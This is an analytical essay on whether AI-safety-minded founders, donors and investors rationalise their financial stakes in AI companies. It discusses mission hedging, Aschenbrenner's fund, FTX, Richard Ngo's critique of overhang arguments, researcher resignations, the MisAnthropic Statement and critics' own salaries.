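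A spokesman for Moskovitz and his wife said the couple moved their whole stake in Anthropic, now worth billions, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. This makes greed a poor explanation for anything Moskovitz has said about Anthropic since. But the spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check who controls the shares or whether the proceeds will go to AI safety.

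Sam Bankman-Fried invested about a year after the other two and put in far more. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, bought $500 million of non-voting shares in 2022. It went bankrupt that November, and its administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, at prices valuing Anthropic at less than $20 billion. Even after dilution from later share issues, the stake would have been worth tens of billions of dollars at the listing. The $1.3 billion went to FTX's creditors, so none of the returns from the largest investment in Anthropic by an effective altruist paid for safety work.

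The 2021 round and the FTX purchase totaled $624 million, less than 0.5% of the $141 billion that Anthropic raised before its listing. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) names Amazon and Google among the investors who made enormous gains. So if the aim was to displace investors who don't care about safety, the early investors did so only at the start. Early money can matter more than its size suggests, but whether Anthropic could have raised it elsewhere is disputed.

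### Mission hedging

Tallinn's third reason, that his donations are most needed when AI moves fastest, is an informal version of mission hedging. This means investing in what makes a problem worse, to have more money to fight it if it grows. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran introduced the term, and her *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019) showed that a charitable foundation can sometimes do more good by holding extra shares in companies it objects to. For example, a climate foundation might buy oil shares so that it has more money if the world burns more oil than expected, which is when it needs money most. The foundation would be poorer if the world burned less, but it would also have less to do.

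We can try the same logic on AI with invented numbers. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. A dollar in AI shares becomes $2.50 if AI advances quickly and $0.50 if it advances slowly. A dollar in an index fund, which holds a small piece of many companies, becomes $1.50 either way. Both return $1.50 on average, so an investor who cared only about average returns would have no reason to prefer either.

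A donor also cares how much good each dollar does. Suppose a dollar spent on safety does one unit of good if AI progresses slowly. If AI progresses fast, the same dollar might do three units because the work is more urgent, or only half a unit because it comes too late.

| Good done by a dollar if AI moves fast | AI shares | Index fund |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | (2.50 × 3 + 0.50 × 1) ÷ 2 = 4.0 | (1.50 × 3 + 1.50 × 1) ÷ 2 = 3.0 |
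| Half a unit | (2.50 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 1) ÷ 2 = 0.875 | (1.50 × 0.5 + 1.50 × 1) ÷ 2 = 1.125 |

AI shares return more than the alternative in the fast case and less in the slow one. With these returns, they are the better choice whenever a dollar does more good in the fast case than in the slow one. If the shares returned less on average, that difference would have to be larger. For example, if they paid only $2.10 in the fast case, a dollar would have to do at least 1.67 times as much good there as in the slow case for the shares to be worth holding.

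Nobody knows which row of the table is more realistic. If AI is moving fast and nobody knows how to control it, one more research team could be unusually valuable. But research takes years, and a donor cannot hire experienced people who don't exist yet. Other people may also have made fortunes from fast-moving AI and become worried, which would leave fewer good projects for the next donor to fund. Which row applies depends largely on whether the donor gets rich two years before the crucial decisions, as in the first row, or holds shares that peak as the danger arrives, as in the second.

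The example also assumes that AI shares rise when AI moves fast, and they might not. Rivals could compete away the profits, or a government could take control of the leading companies. Across American industries between 1973 and 2013, revenue growth and share returns were only weakly correlated, at about 0.2 on average. A donor who bought AI shares as a hedge would therefore be taking a large risk for uncertain protection. Some donors already take part of that risk through index funds. *Investing in light of AI risk* estimates that firms at the AI frontier make up nearly 30% of a popular fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

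Finally, buying the shares may speed up AI. In the first row of the table, each dollar in AI shares does one more unit of good than a dollar in the index fund. If each dollar also does more than one unit of harm by speeding up AI, the index fund would have been the better choice. This risk depends mainly on who receives the money. When a donor buys Nvidia shares on the stock exchange, she pays another investor, and Nvidia gets nothing. If she hadn't bought them, someone else probably would have, at almost the same price. When Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, their money went to the company, which could spend it on computing power and staff. Most of the money from the November 2026 listing also went to the company.

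Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer, advises against investing in any AI company that could plausibly be short of funds. By that standard, buying a small number of shares in a huge listed company is fairly harmless. Funding a new AI company is much harder to defend, though it also offers donors the largest gains.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment fund raises the same problem on a larger scale. Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people until 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that AI could match human experts by about 2027, and that companies would soon need far more chips and electricity than the world was preparing to supply. He then started a fund of the same name, backed by Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors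 Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

By the summer of 2025 the fund was managing more than $1.5 billion, after gaining 47% in the first half of the year. Its regulatory filing for the end of 2025 listed positions of more than $5 billion, though such filings count some options at the full value of the underlying shares, which can be much more than the fund paid for the options. During 2025 it invested in power companies, chipmakers such as Intel, and data centre operators, including CoreWeave and Core Scientific. It also held a stake in Anthropic.

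Aschenbrenner justified his investment firm mainly by saying he could see what was coming. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that his firm would understand AI far better than the people who manage money in New York. His results so far have supported him, but this is a reason to expect high returns and has little bearing on safety. The gains from an investment fund belong mostly to its clients, who can spend them as they like. Aschenbrenner could give away his own share, and the fund's success may also make investors and officials more willing to listen to his warnings.

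Critics object that the fund finances companies that ease the bottlenecks in AI progress. Aschenbrenner argued in his essays that power and chips would hold AI back, and his fund then bought shares in the companies that supply them. He could reply that it bought most of those shares from other investors, and that a few billion dollars is small compared with the hundreds of billions that technology companies spend on data centres each year. This defence is reasonable for shares in a giant like Intel but weaker for smaller data-centre firms, which often raise money by selling new shares or borrowing against their prospects. A higher share price makes both cheaper, so a well-known investor who pushes the price up can help these firms build faster.

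### FTX

Before he joined OpenAI, Aschenbrenner had worked for the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the first very large fortune that anyone had set out to make for effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when MacAskill suggested to him that he could do more good by earning to give than by working for a charity. He became a trader, gave away about half his pay, and founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019. Forbes estimated his fortune at $26 billion at its peak. The Future Fund opened in February 2022 and aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, with AI safety as one of its main causes.

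Bankman-Fried said openly that his aims justified unusual risks. He argued that a donor can always find more people to help, and so should come close to maximising the average outcome, even at a high risk of losing everything. An ordinary billionaire has good reason to be more cautious, because a second billion adds little to one person's comfort. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. After ten rounds, the average outcome is 22% better than at the start, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840.

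FTX failed because of fraud, though Bankman-Fried had also taken enormous risks. FTX was supposed to keep its customers' deposits safe, but Alameda borrowed billions of dollars from them through a secret exemption from FTX's normal limits, and Bankman-Fried spent the money on investments, property, political donations and charity. When customers rushed to withdraw in November 2022, FTX was about $8 billion short. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The administrators eventually recovered enough, partly by selling the Anthropic shares, to repay most customers the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the collapse, with interest.

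It is still unclear how far Sam Bankman-Fried believed in the altruism. In messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper shortly after FTX collapsed, he agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, though he later said he had not meant the messages to be public. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud, testified that he considered himself a utilitarian, someone who judges acts only by their consequences, and that he did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. The messages suggest that he used earning to give as a cover, but if Ellison is right, he may have meant it, which is more troubling for its advocates.

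Defenders of earning to give mostly blamed Bankman-Fried's fraud and still considered the idea sound. Within days, MacAskill said that if Bankman-Fried had deceived his customers, he had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. MacAskill also pointed to his own earlier writing against doing harm for a good end. 80,000 Hours kept earning to give among the careers it recommends. This defence seems right for most people who earn to give, since a software engineer who gives away a third of her salary does not control customers' deposits. It is less convincing for people who seek billions, because the reasoning that encouraged Bankman-Fried to gamble applies to anyone who thinks good causes can always use more money.

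Effective altruists could have given a good answer to that reasoning before the collapse. Money for a cause has diminishing returns, because the best projects get funded first and a small field can absorb only so much. A ruined donor also does more damage than an average return reflects. The Future Fund had committed about $160 million by September 2022, and two months later its staff resigned, saying the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. Some researchers lost money they were counting on, and others had to consider returning money they had already spent. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to repay about $27 million to the bankrupt company.

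## The case that these arguments are rationalisations

Founders, donors and investors defend their choices by comparing the world as it is with one in which they had stayed out. Nobody can observe that other world, so they have to guess what it would be like, and critics think their guesses favour whatever they already wanted to do. Richard Ngo, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, makes the fullest version of this criticism and includes himself in it.

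### How convenient arguments win

*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) begins with the plan that much of the AI safety movement adopted in the 2010s. The plan was to advance alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, faster than capabilities research, which makes them more powerful. Researchers therefore judged a project by asking how the future would differ with and without it.

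Arguments of this kind can support almost any decision. Suppose a company offers a researcher a job making its chatbot better at following instructions. She could justify accepting it by reasoning that an obedient chatbot is safer, that someone more careless would otherwise take the job, or that an impressive product will alert governments to the danger. She could equally justify declining it by reasoning that the product will attract investors and start a race. Any of these might be true and she can't measure them, so her conclusion depends on which ones she dwells on.

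Ngo thinks that money, status and the wish to matter often decide whether people see founding an AI company or seeking wealth as safety work. Greed is only part of his explanation. Many people in the field, he writes, "really want to pull some lever that feels important", and the biggest levers tend to be close to money and power. An idealist who wants to change history will therefore be drawn to the same job as a careerist who wants to be rich, and probably to the same arguments for it. If that is right, founders who give away their fortunes have removed only one of the motives that could have misled them.

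Biased people can still reach the truth together if they criticise one another. Physicists get attached to their theories, but their rivals enjoy finding the mistakes. According to Ngo, the safety movement lacked this protection because its members were afraid to criticise powerful people in public and strongly inclined to assume good faith. They seldom said aloud that a colleague's argument looked self-serving. By his account, safety-minded researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic ended up doing much of the work that led to modern chatbots.

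He calls this "pessimization", meaning that people bring about the opposite of what they set out to achieve. People who tend to do this, he argues, can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that fails to hold them to account. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, since that would require the kind of guess about alternative histories that he distrusts. He also doesn't blame bad character, because he thinks alignment researchers care more about their effect on the world than any other group of their size.

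This restraint leaves a gap in the argument. One reader pointed out that the people Ngo criticises never promised to avoid speeding up AI in every case. They said that other benefits could outweigh the harm, so Ngo would have to weigh the two to show that they failed by their own standards. Ngo replied that he was relying on other signs of rationalisation, such as how often people appealed to an alternative history without spelling it out, and how little they revised their views after ChatGPT. In *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, another critic objects that ordinary failures explain most of his cases, and that looking at the particular causes is more useful. Researchers who helped to build the first chatbots may simply have misjudged how much the public would like them.

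### The overhang argument

Ngo's best example is the argument about overhangs. An overhang is the room for sudden progress, such as idle chips, that builds up during a delay. If AI software stood still for five years while chipmakers kept producing, a breakthrough in the sixth year might take AI from harmless to dangerous in weeks. Some safety researchers concluded that it was better to make progress now and use up the easy improvements, so that later progress would be slower and less dangerous.

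Suppose, using invented dates, that without extra work today AI would come close to a dangerous level in 2032. Chips would be plentiful by then, so AI would need only one more year to get beyond human control. If extra work today brought the first date forward to 2028, when there would be fewer chips, the last stage would take two years. The world would lose four years of warning but gain a year in which researchers could study nearly dangerous systems and governments could see them. The extra work would make the world safer if that year were worth more than the four lost. Someone who agrees with Amodei that studying the models of 2023 would have been like studying bacteria might well think it would be.

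A small change in the assumptions reverses the result. Suppose the early success excites investors, who pay for so many chips that there are as many in 2028 as there would otherwise have been in 2032. The last stretch then takes one year either way, so the extra work has lost four years with no benefit. Investors have in fact been very excited. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of the growth of the American economy in the first nine months of 2025.

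Ngo complains that people filled in these assumptions by choosing the input to AI that they wanted to speed up, then taking for granted, often without saying so, that some other input would hold AI back. For example, a researcher might improve algorithms because she expects chips to be the limit. An investor might pay for chip factories because he expects a shortage of skilled engineers, and a campaigner might win visas for foreign engineers because she expects algorithms to be the limit. Each may have a sound argument if the other two do nothing, but together they speed up all three inputs, so nothing is left to hold AI back. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limit is always whatever safety people haven't yet decided to work on.

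Ngo has real cases in mind. Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, wrote that more investment in AI agents now would significantly slow progress later. Christiano also preferred that the decisive training runs cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because spending would then have less room to jump. Others in the movement have worked on visas for AI researchers, and some have considered starting a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values. Ngo writes that Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's investment fund, put $400 million into easing a bottleneck in chip production. Some of Ngo's readers objected to counting the fund as part of the safety movement.

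Sam Altman also used the overhang argument. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help relieve a hardware overhang, which makes sense only if chips stay scarce. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. This accusation is harsher than anything Ngo says about Christiano. Altman may instead have changed his mind as demand for chips grew, but in that case he should have given his staff a new argument.

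One defender of the argument reasonably replied that it had always been about how fast AI improves once it is nearly dangerous, not when dangerous AI arrives, so showing that AI came sooner doesn't refute it. Defenders disagreed with Ngo most sharply about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. Ngo thought this prospect defeated the argument, because the chip shortage would no longer slow AI progress. The defender answered that even such a process would run more slowly with fewer chips. Another reader thought self-improving AI was now likely to arrive just as spending on chips rose fastest, which would make the timing about as bad as possible.

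Samuel Marks leads a safety research team at Anthropic and defended much of what Ngo attacked, but he said that the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect". So people who relied on them to choose a career were probably too confident. That doesn't show that money or status made them overconfident, because forecasting AI is hard enough that a disinterested person could have made the same mistake.

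### Ngo's evidence against himself

Ngo says that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He remembers Altman making the overhang argument, and "flinching away" from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman at his word. He never publicly criticised the company while he worked there. When he reread an old post by Adam Shimi, one of the few before ChatGPT to discuss the movement's silence about AI companies, he found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was scared that safety researchers would alienate OpenAI, and says he was horrified to be reminded how sycophantic he used to be.

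He also doesn't take credit for leaving OpenAI, which he did mainly because his team dissolved, and he says the money and standing he gained there should make readers more sceptical of him. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even a paper on scaling laws, which describe how predictably models improve as they grow and which led many researchers to take powerful AI seriously. When a reader produced evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, he quickly and publicly retracted the claim, even though it had suited his thesis.

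A confession like this is more credible than an accusation, because the speaker has something to lose by making it. But people are bad at judging their own past motives, and someone who has come to believe a theory of self-deception will tend to reinterpret his past to fit it. Ngo may also have had less to lose than it seems. One reader said that Ngo's contrarian views had brought him more respect than he had at OpenAI, and that he too might be following incentives.

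Other people's recollections were mixed. A researcher who had worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI agreed that the essay captured much of what had happened, but said it didn't describe his own reasoning, and that he had argued against some of the projects at the time. A self-deceived person would say the same thing as a clear-headed one, which is a weakness in the theory because almost any reply from the accused fits it. Marks gave a more useful answer. He said he would have made most of Christiano's choices himself, and that he should rethink his career if those choices had made things worse. But he didn't think Ngo had shown this, because the essay gave so little attention to the benefits of alignment research.

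Jan Kulveit of ACS, a research group in Prague, described how the field rewards people for building AI. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways of making language models more capable, such as letting them work through a problem in writing, but published none of them. It got almost no credit for its restraint, because outsiders couldn't see what it had held back, and it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A group that published the same ideas would probably have become larger and better known. So the field could fill up with people who sincerely favour building AI, even if self-interest never changed anyone's beliefs.

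Kulveit thinks that people's estimates of the danger shift until a well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, so they rarely see themselves as endangering everyone for money. Clever people are no less prone to this, in his view, because they invent cleverer justifications. Another reader answered that he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job but would much rather not die. This is a problem for any simple theory of self-interest, since a selfish person who truly believed that AI might kill him would have a strong reason not to build it. The theory works best for people who accept the danger in the abstract, think it is some way off, or believe that their own efforts will reduce it.

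### Suspicious convergence

Ngo's account has two precursors. One is *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), an essay by Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist. It opens with Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she is more interested in human welfare, Oliver then argues that donating to the opera is best for that too.

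His second claim is surprising even if art is good for people. Fast runners tend to throw well, but the best sprinter is not the best discus thrower. Top athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. There are also many good runners, and one of them probably has some other talent that makes her throw better than the best sprinter. Choosing a career is similar. If a graduate has 100 options, and pay is unrelated to how much good a job does, the best-paid job has a 1 in 100 chance of also being the best for the world. The chance is higher if better-paid jobs tend to do more good, but it stays low unless the correlation is very strong.

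Lewis suggests that learning something important should change a person's plans, and that it is suspicious if he only finds new reasons for what he was already doing. Critics see this pattern in AI when a young man who loves machine learning comes to believe that it could kill everyone, then concludes that the best response is to take a better-paid job in machine learning.

Founders have a better defence than Oliver, since a race to the top works only if the careful company makes money. This would explain why a good safety company also makes its founders rich, but not why founding one was better for safety than anything else they could have done. Lewis thinks that people who reason with a bias typically stop just before making that comparison. They find a real benefit in their existing plan, call the alternatives speculative, and don't check whether those are any more speculative than their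 own plan. A founder who claimed only that his company did some good and paid well would be much less open to suspicion of rationalising.

Lewis also proposed ways of separating bias from expertise, since opera lovers might know something about opera that other people don't. One is to compare people who worked in machine learning before they worried about it with people who worried first. If the first group favours building AI much more than the second, that suggests bias in one group or the other. Single cases are harder to judge. Amodei was discussing AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2014, the year Amodei went to work on AI at the Chinese company Baidu, so he seems to have started doing both at about the same time.

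Lewis admitted to the same fault. He had once made suspicious arguments for charities that fight global poverty, and he doubted that his decision to stay in medicine had much to do with its merits. He couldn't think of good examples of the fault among people working on the far future, a group that then included most AI safety researchers. He suspected that this was due to either his own bias or the obscurity of their field. He thought they would make the mistake more often if the field became less obscure, and within a few years some of them owned shares worth millions.

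The other early version of this argument is Ben Hoffman's 2017 blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He described good people who worried about AI, had money but no technical expertise, and gave the money to people they trusted. Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant ever, to OpenAI, in return for a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. The grant was bigger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four AI safety institutes combined. Hoffman wrote that the money had gone to "the thing most likely to make that exact problem worse".

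He argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superhuman AI. If it did, a second strong laboratory would make DeepMind hurry, and publishing the results would help less careful groups catch up. If it did not, which he thought more likely, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from people working on the real problem. Several readers disputed the first part of this argument. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious AI laboratories before OpenAI existed, and one reader thought DeepMind's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had done far more to start a race in Asia. Another argued that people would listen to safety proposals from a laboratory that also did excellent research.

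Hoffman had asked many people in the field about this. They often tried to construct a case for OpenAI, but he found nobody willing to defend its original design as their own opinion. He called this puzzling and didn't explain it. Nine years later Ngo cited the comments on the post as evidence of how reluctant the movement had been to challenge powerful people. Politeness may have contributed to that reluctance, since some of the critics' friends worked at OpenAI and Hoffman had once shared a house with Christiano.

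### How much a stake weakens testimony

Lewis gives the example of a Christian apologist who argues that the evidence favours belief in God. Her arguments may be good, but she has probably chosen them to support her side, so a listener who finds them persuasive should be somewhat less convinced than he feels. Invented numbers can illustrate how large this discount might be for someone with a stake in an AI company.

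Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain AI company makes the world safer. He asks an expert with no stake in it, who would endorse 80% of companies that make the world safer and 20% of those that don't. Out of 200 companies like this one, 100 would make the world safer, and she would endorse 80 of those and 20 of the others. Since 80 of her 100 endorsements would be correct, hearing one should raise the listener's belief to 80%.

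An expert who owns shares might endorse the company 95% of the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Out of the same 200 companies, she would endorse 95 good ones and 80 others, so only about 54% of her endorsements would be correct. A listener would learn almost nothing from her endorsement, because she would probably have given it either way.

| Expert | Belief after she endorses the company | Belief after she declines to |
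|---|---|---|
| No stake | 80% | 20% |
| Owns shares | 54% | 20% |

Her endorsement still raises his belief a little, so her stake gives him no reason to think the claim false. If she declines to endorse the company, he should take her as seriously as he would the expert with no stake. She would decline to endorse only 5 of the good companies but 20 of the others, so his belief should fall to 20%.

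Agreement among several shareholders offsets some of the discount. On these figures, about eight shareholders who reached their views independently would be as persuasive as one expert with no stake. But colleagues read the same memos, eat lunch together and hire people who agree with them, so agreement among eight employees of one company is much weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent witnesses.

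The most important figure is the 80% chance that a shareholder would endorse a company that was doing harm. Someone with a higher opinion of AI researchers might put it at 40%, in which case the shareholder's endorsement would raise the listener's belief to about 70%. Ngo's theory in effect supports a high figure, because arguments about alternative histories are so flexible that an intelligent person can nearly always find one that suits her.

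### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Ngo had complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's move from holding back to leading the field. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and that he left because of fears about AI that improves itself. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) dates his announcement to Tuesday 8 September.

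In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes the researcher as writing of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He urged other researchers to ask whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He thus accepted that his colleagues were sincere, but attacked the argument that AI development is inevitable.

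He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Anthropic was then preparing to list at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, so he probably gave up a lot of money. That is good evidence that he meant what he said, though people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. In a company of more than 5,000, somebody will disagree with the plan whether or not it is a good one, so his departure alone is weaker evidence about Anthropic than it might appear from the table.

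Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superhuman AI. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

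These are unusual things for employees to say about a company shortly before it sells shares, so they deserve more weight than routine praise. But Hubinger and Marks confirmed that AI is dangerous without saying that Anthropic should stop, and on that question they have the same stake as their colleagues. Marks's explanation combines a reason the founders would accept (the careless competitor) with one their critics stress (the need to make money). An employee would find it hard to tell how much each reason contributes to his own decision to stay.

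### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a declaration against the company. The statement says that Anthropic is racing its rivals to self-improving AI, despite having warned that people could lose control of such systems or use them to concentrate power. It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

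The signatories seldom agree about AI. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks nobody should build superhuman AI, and three leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who, as "Beff Jezos", founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes freely available models, signed too, as did the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. Another signatory, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on language models at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Ngo names him as one of the safety researchers who did most to get DeepMind to start building large ones.

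Such a broad coalition is harder to dismiss as one faction with a grudge, but the statement's wording made it easier to assemble. The statement says that Anthropic warns of disaster, but not whether the warning is correct. Soares can sign because he thinks the danger is real and Anthropic is adding to it, and Verdon can sign even if he thinks the company exaggerates the danger. They agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its words, but they may agree on little else.

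The critics may also disagree about which charge they are making. "Safety branding" and "quietly weakened" suggest a company that knows what it is doing. But Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", according to Constantin (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. He is describing self-deception, which calls for different evidence. A leaked memo in which executives mocked their own safety policy would support the charge of knowing deception and undermine the charge of self-deception.

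Some signatories also have interests at stake. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and now runs another AI company, while Verdon and the programmer George Hotz run technology companies of their own. Readers have as much reason to discount their testimony as that of Anthropic's shareholders. This hardly applies to the eminent mathematicians Peter Scholze and James Maynard, who have nothing obvious to gain, but neither has special knowledge of how Anthropic makes decisions. Researchers who hope for grants from Anthropic's shareholders had a financial reason not to sign.

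According to Constantin, the organisers' three main complaints are that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its promises to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Around the time of the listing, Anthropic generally answered critics with its "race to the top" argument. On the particular complaints, Amodei had already called for mandatory speed limits on self-improving AI and admitted to mishandling the draft bill.

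A company can consistently call for rules that would slow all AI developers while moving as fast as its competitors, if slowing down alone would only let less careful developers get ahead. This is more or less Anthropic's position. But it would also suit a company that wanted only to win, since it requires no sacrifice until a government or a competitor acts. The signatories' complaint about lobbying is therefore the most damaging of the three if it is true, because a company that believes only common rules can make it safe to slow down has no good reason to weaken them.

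Opponents of AI regulation say that companies talk about catastrophe to bring about regulatory capture, in which a business shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they hamper its competitors instead. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition in the United States, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle and bootleggers got rich from the ban. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulation can favour large companies in this way, since a safety audit that costs $10 million would hardly trouble Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. But the accusation fits California's SB 53 badly, because the law's heaviest duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Andreessen's firm also invests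 in the start-ups that new rules might burden, which is a reason to be sceptical of his argument too. And companies have not always found it profitable to talk about danger. In a reply to Ngo, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalled that the company used to guide researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism, and that colleagues had to lobby for months to change this.

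## The case for judging the argument and not the motive

Almost everyone who argues about AI for a living, including those who warn against it, would lose something by changing their mind. So defenders of AI founders want critics to show what is wrong with an argument instead of asking who profits from it. They also say that money has visibly corrupted very few people, that staying out of AI companies has its own drawbacks, and that insiders can do things outsiders can't.

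### What the critics earn

A dispute about critics' salaries began with an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered people who had told them their work would destroy the world. They focused on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superhuman AI, which they argued relied on stories and untestable claims. In January 2026 a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nick Laing, who works in global health in Uganda, found its arguments reasonable but suspected motivated reasoning, and thought people with enormous sums at stake should be listened to less.

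Yarrow Bouchard, who had encouraged the reposting, replied that the same suspicion applied to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and both would probably lose their jobs if they said the danger was small. Bouchard thought they might even depend more on their views for their income than Mechanize's founders did, because the founders could use the same technical skills on safety, whereas MIRI needed donors who were afraid of AI.

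ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a compilation of the institute's tax filings, confirms the salaries, listing $599,970 for Yudkowsky and $236,614 for Soares in 2024. But Yudkowsky's high pay is recent. He earned $103,120 in 2014 and $188,233 in 2022, before his salary tripled in 2023. He had been warning about AI since the early 2000s, so the high salary can't have produced his views, though it could discourage him from dropping them.

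Yudkowsky answered that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice and kept his job. In 2001 he told its main backer, who was paying for a direct attempt to build powerful AI, that making AI safe might be a problem in itself. In the early 2020s he declared that the technical work would not be finished in time, and MIRI turned to warning the public. He also said that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. The gift does make him less dependent on his salary. The two changes of mission are less reassuring, because both times he became more worried, so they don't show how MIRI's donors would react if he became less worried.

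MIRI was also raising little money from fear of AI by then. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) records that in 2024 it received $595,907 in donations, slightly less than Yudkowsky's salary, and spent $6.5 million. It was living on its reserves, which came in large part from $25.8 million of donations in 2021. At the end of 2024 it still had $15.2 million, enough for about three more years of similar losses, so Yudkowsky would not have lost his job at once if donors had suddenly left.

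The two sides' stakes also differ in size. A former MIRI intern pointed out that safety researchers at OpenAI start at $310,000 to $460,000 plus shares, while Matthew Barnett of Mechanize would probably become a billionaire if his company succeeded. If Yudkowsky could earn only $200,000 elsewhere, changing his mind would cost him $400,000 a year, or $4 million over a decade. A founder with a 5% chance of owning $1 billion in shares stands to gain $50 million on average, more than 12 times as much. Ordinary employees have far less at stake than founders. Someone with 10,000 Anthropic shares had $830,000 at the offer price, less than a year and a half of Yudkowsky's pay. Pointing out that the critics have a stake too is therefore a fair defense of a mid-level engineer, but a much less convincing defense of a founder.

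Critics and founders don't have simply opposite incentives either. Soares was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google, and could probably earn more at an AI company than he does by opposing them. A founder has no similar financial reason to become a critic, since his shares are worth something only if the company builds its product. But critics and founders both benefit from the belief that AI matters enormously. One reader observed that even junior AI safety researchers earn far more than people who work on malaria or factory farming. If that shared interest has led everyone in the field to exaggerate the importance of AI, comparing the critics' bias with the founders' won't reveal the exaggeration.

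Barnett replied that people overestimate how much money affects opinions and underestimate the effect of friends and colleagues. He noted that many billionaires support higher taxes on themselves. But holding that opinion costs a billionaire almost nothing, because one person's support rarely changes the law, while the decision to start a company can determine a founder's whole fortune. Barnett conceded that the accusation was more plausible against himself than against Yudkowsky.

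Another reader asked Laing which parts of the essay he thought were motivated reasoning. For some parts, that question is a complete reply to his charge. The essay complains that the claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are untestable, and anyone can read the book and judge whether that is true, so it hardly matters who made the complaint. The founders' motives matter more for Mechanize's belief that rapid automation will turn out well, because nobody can check it yet and much of the evidence is the founders' own judgement.

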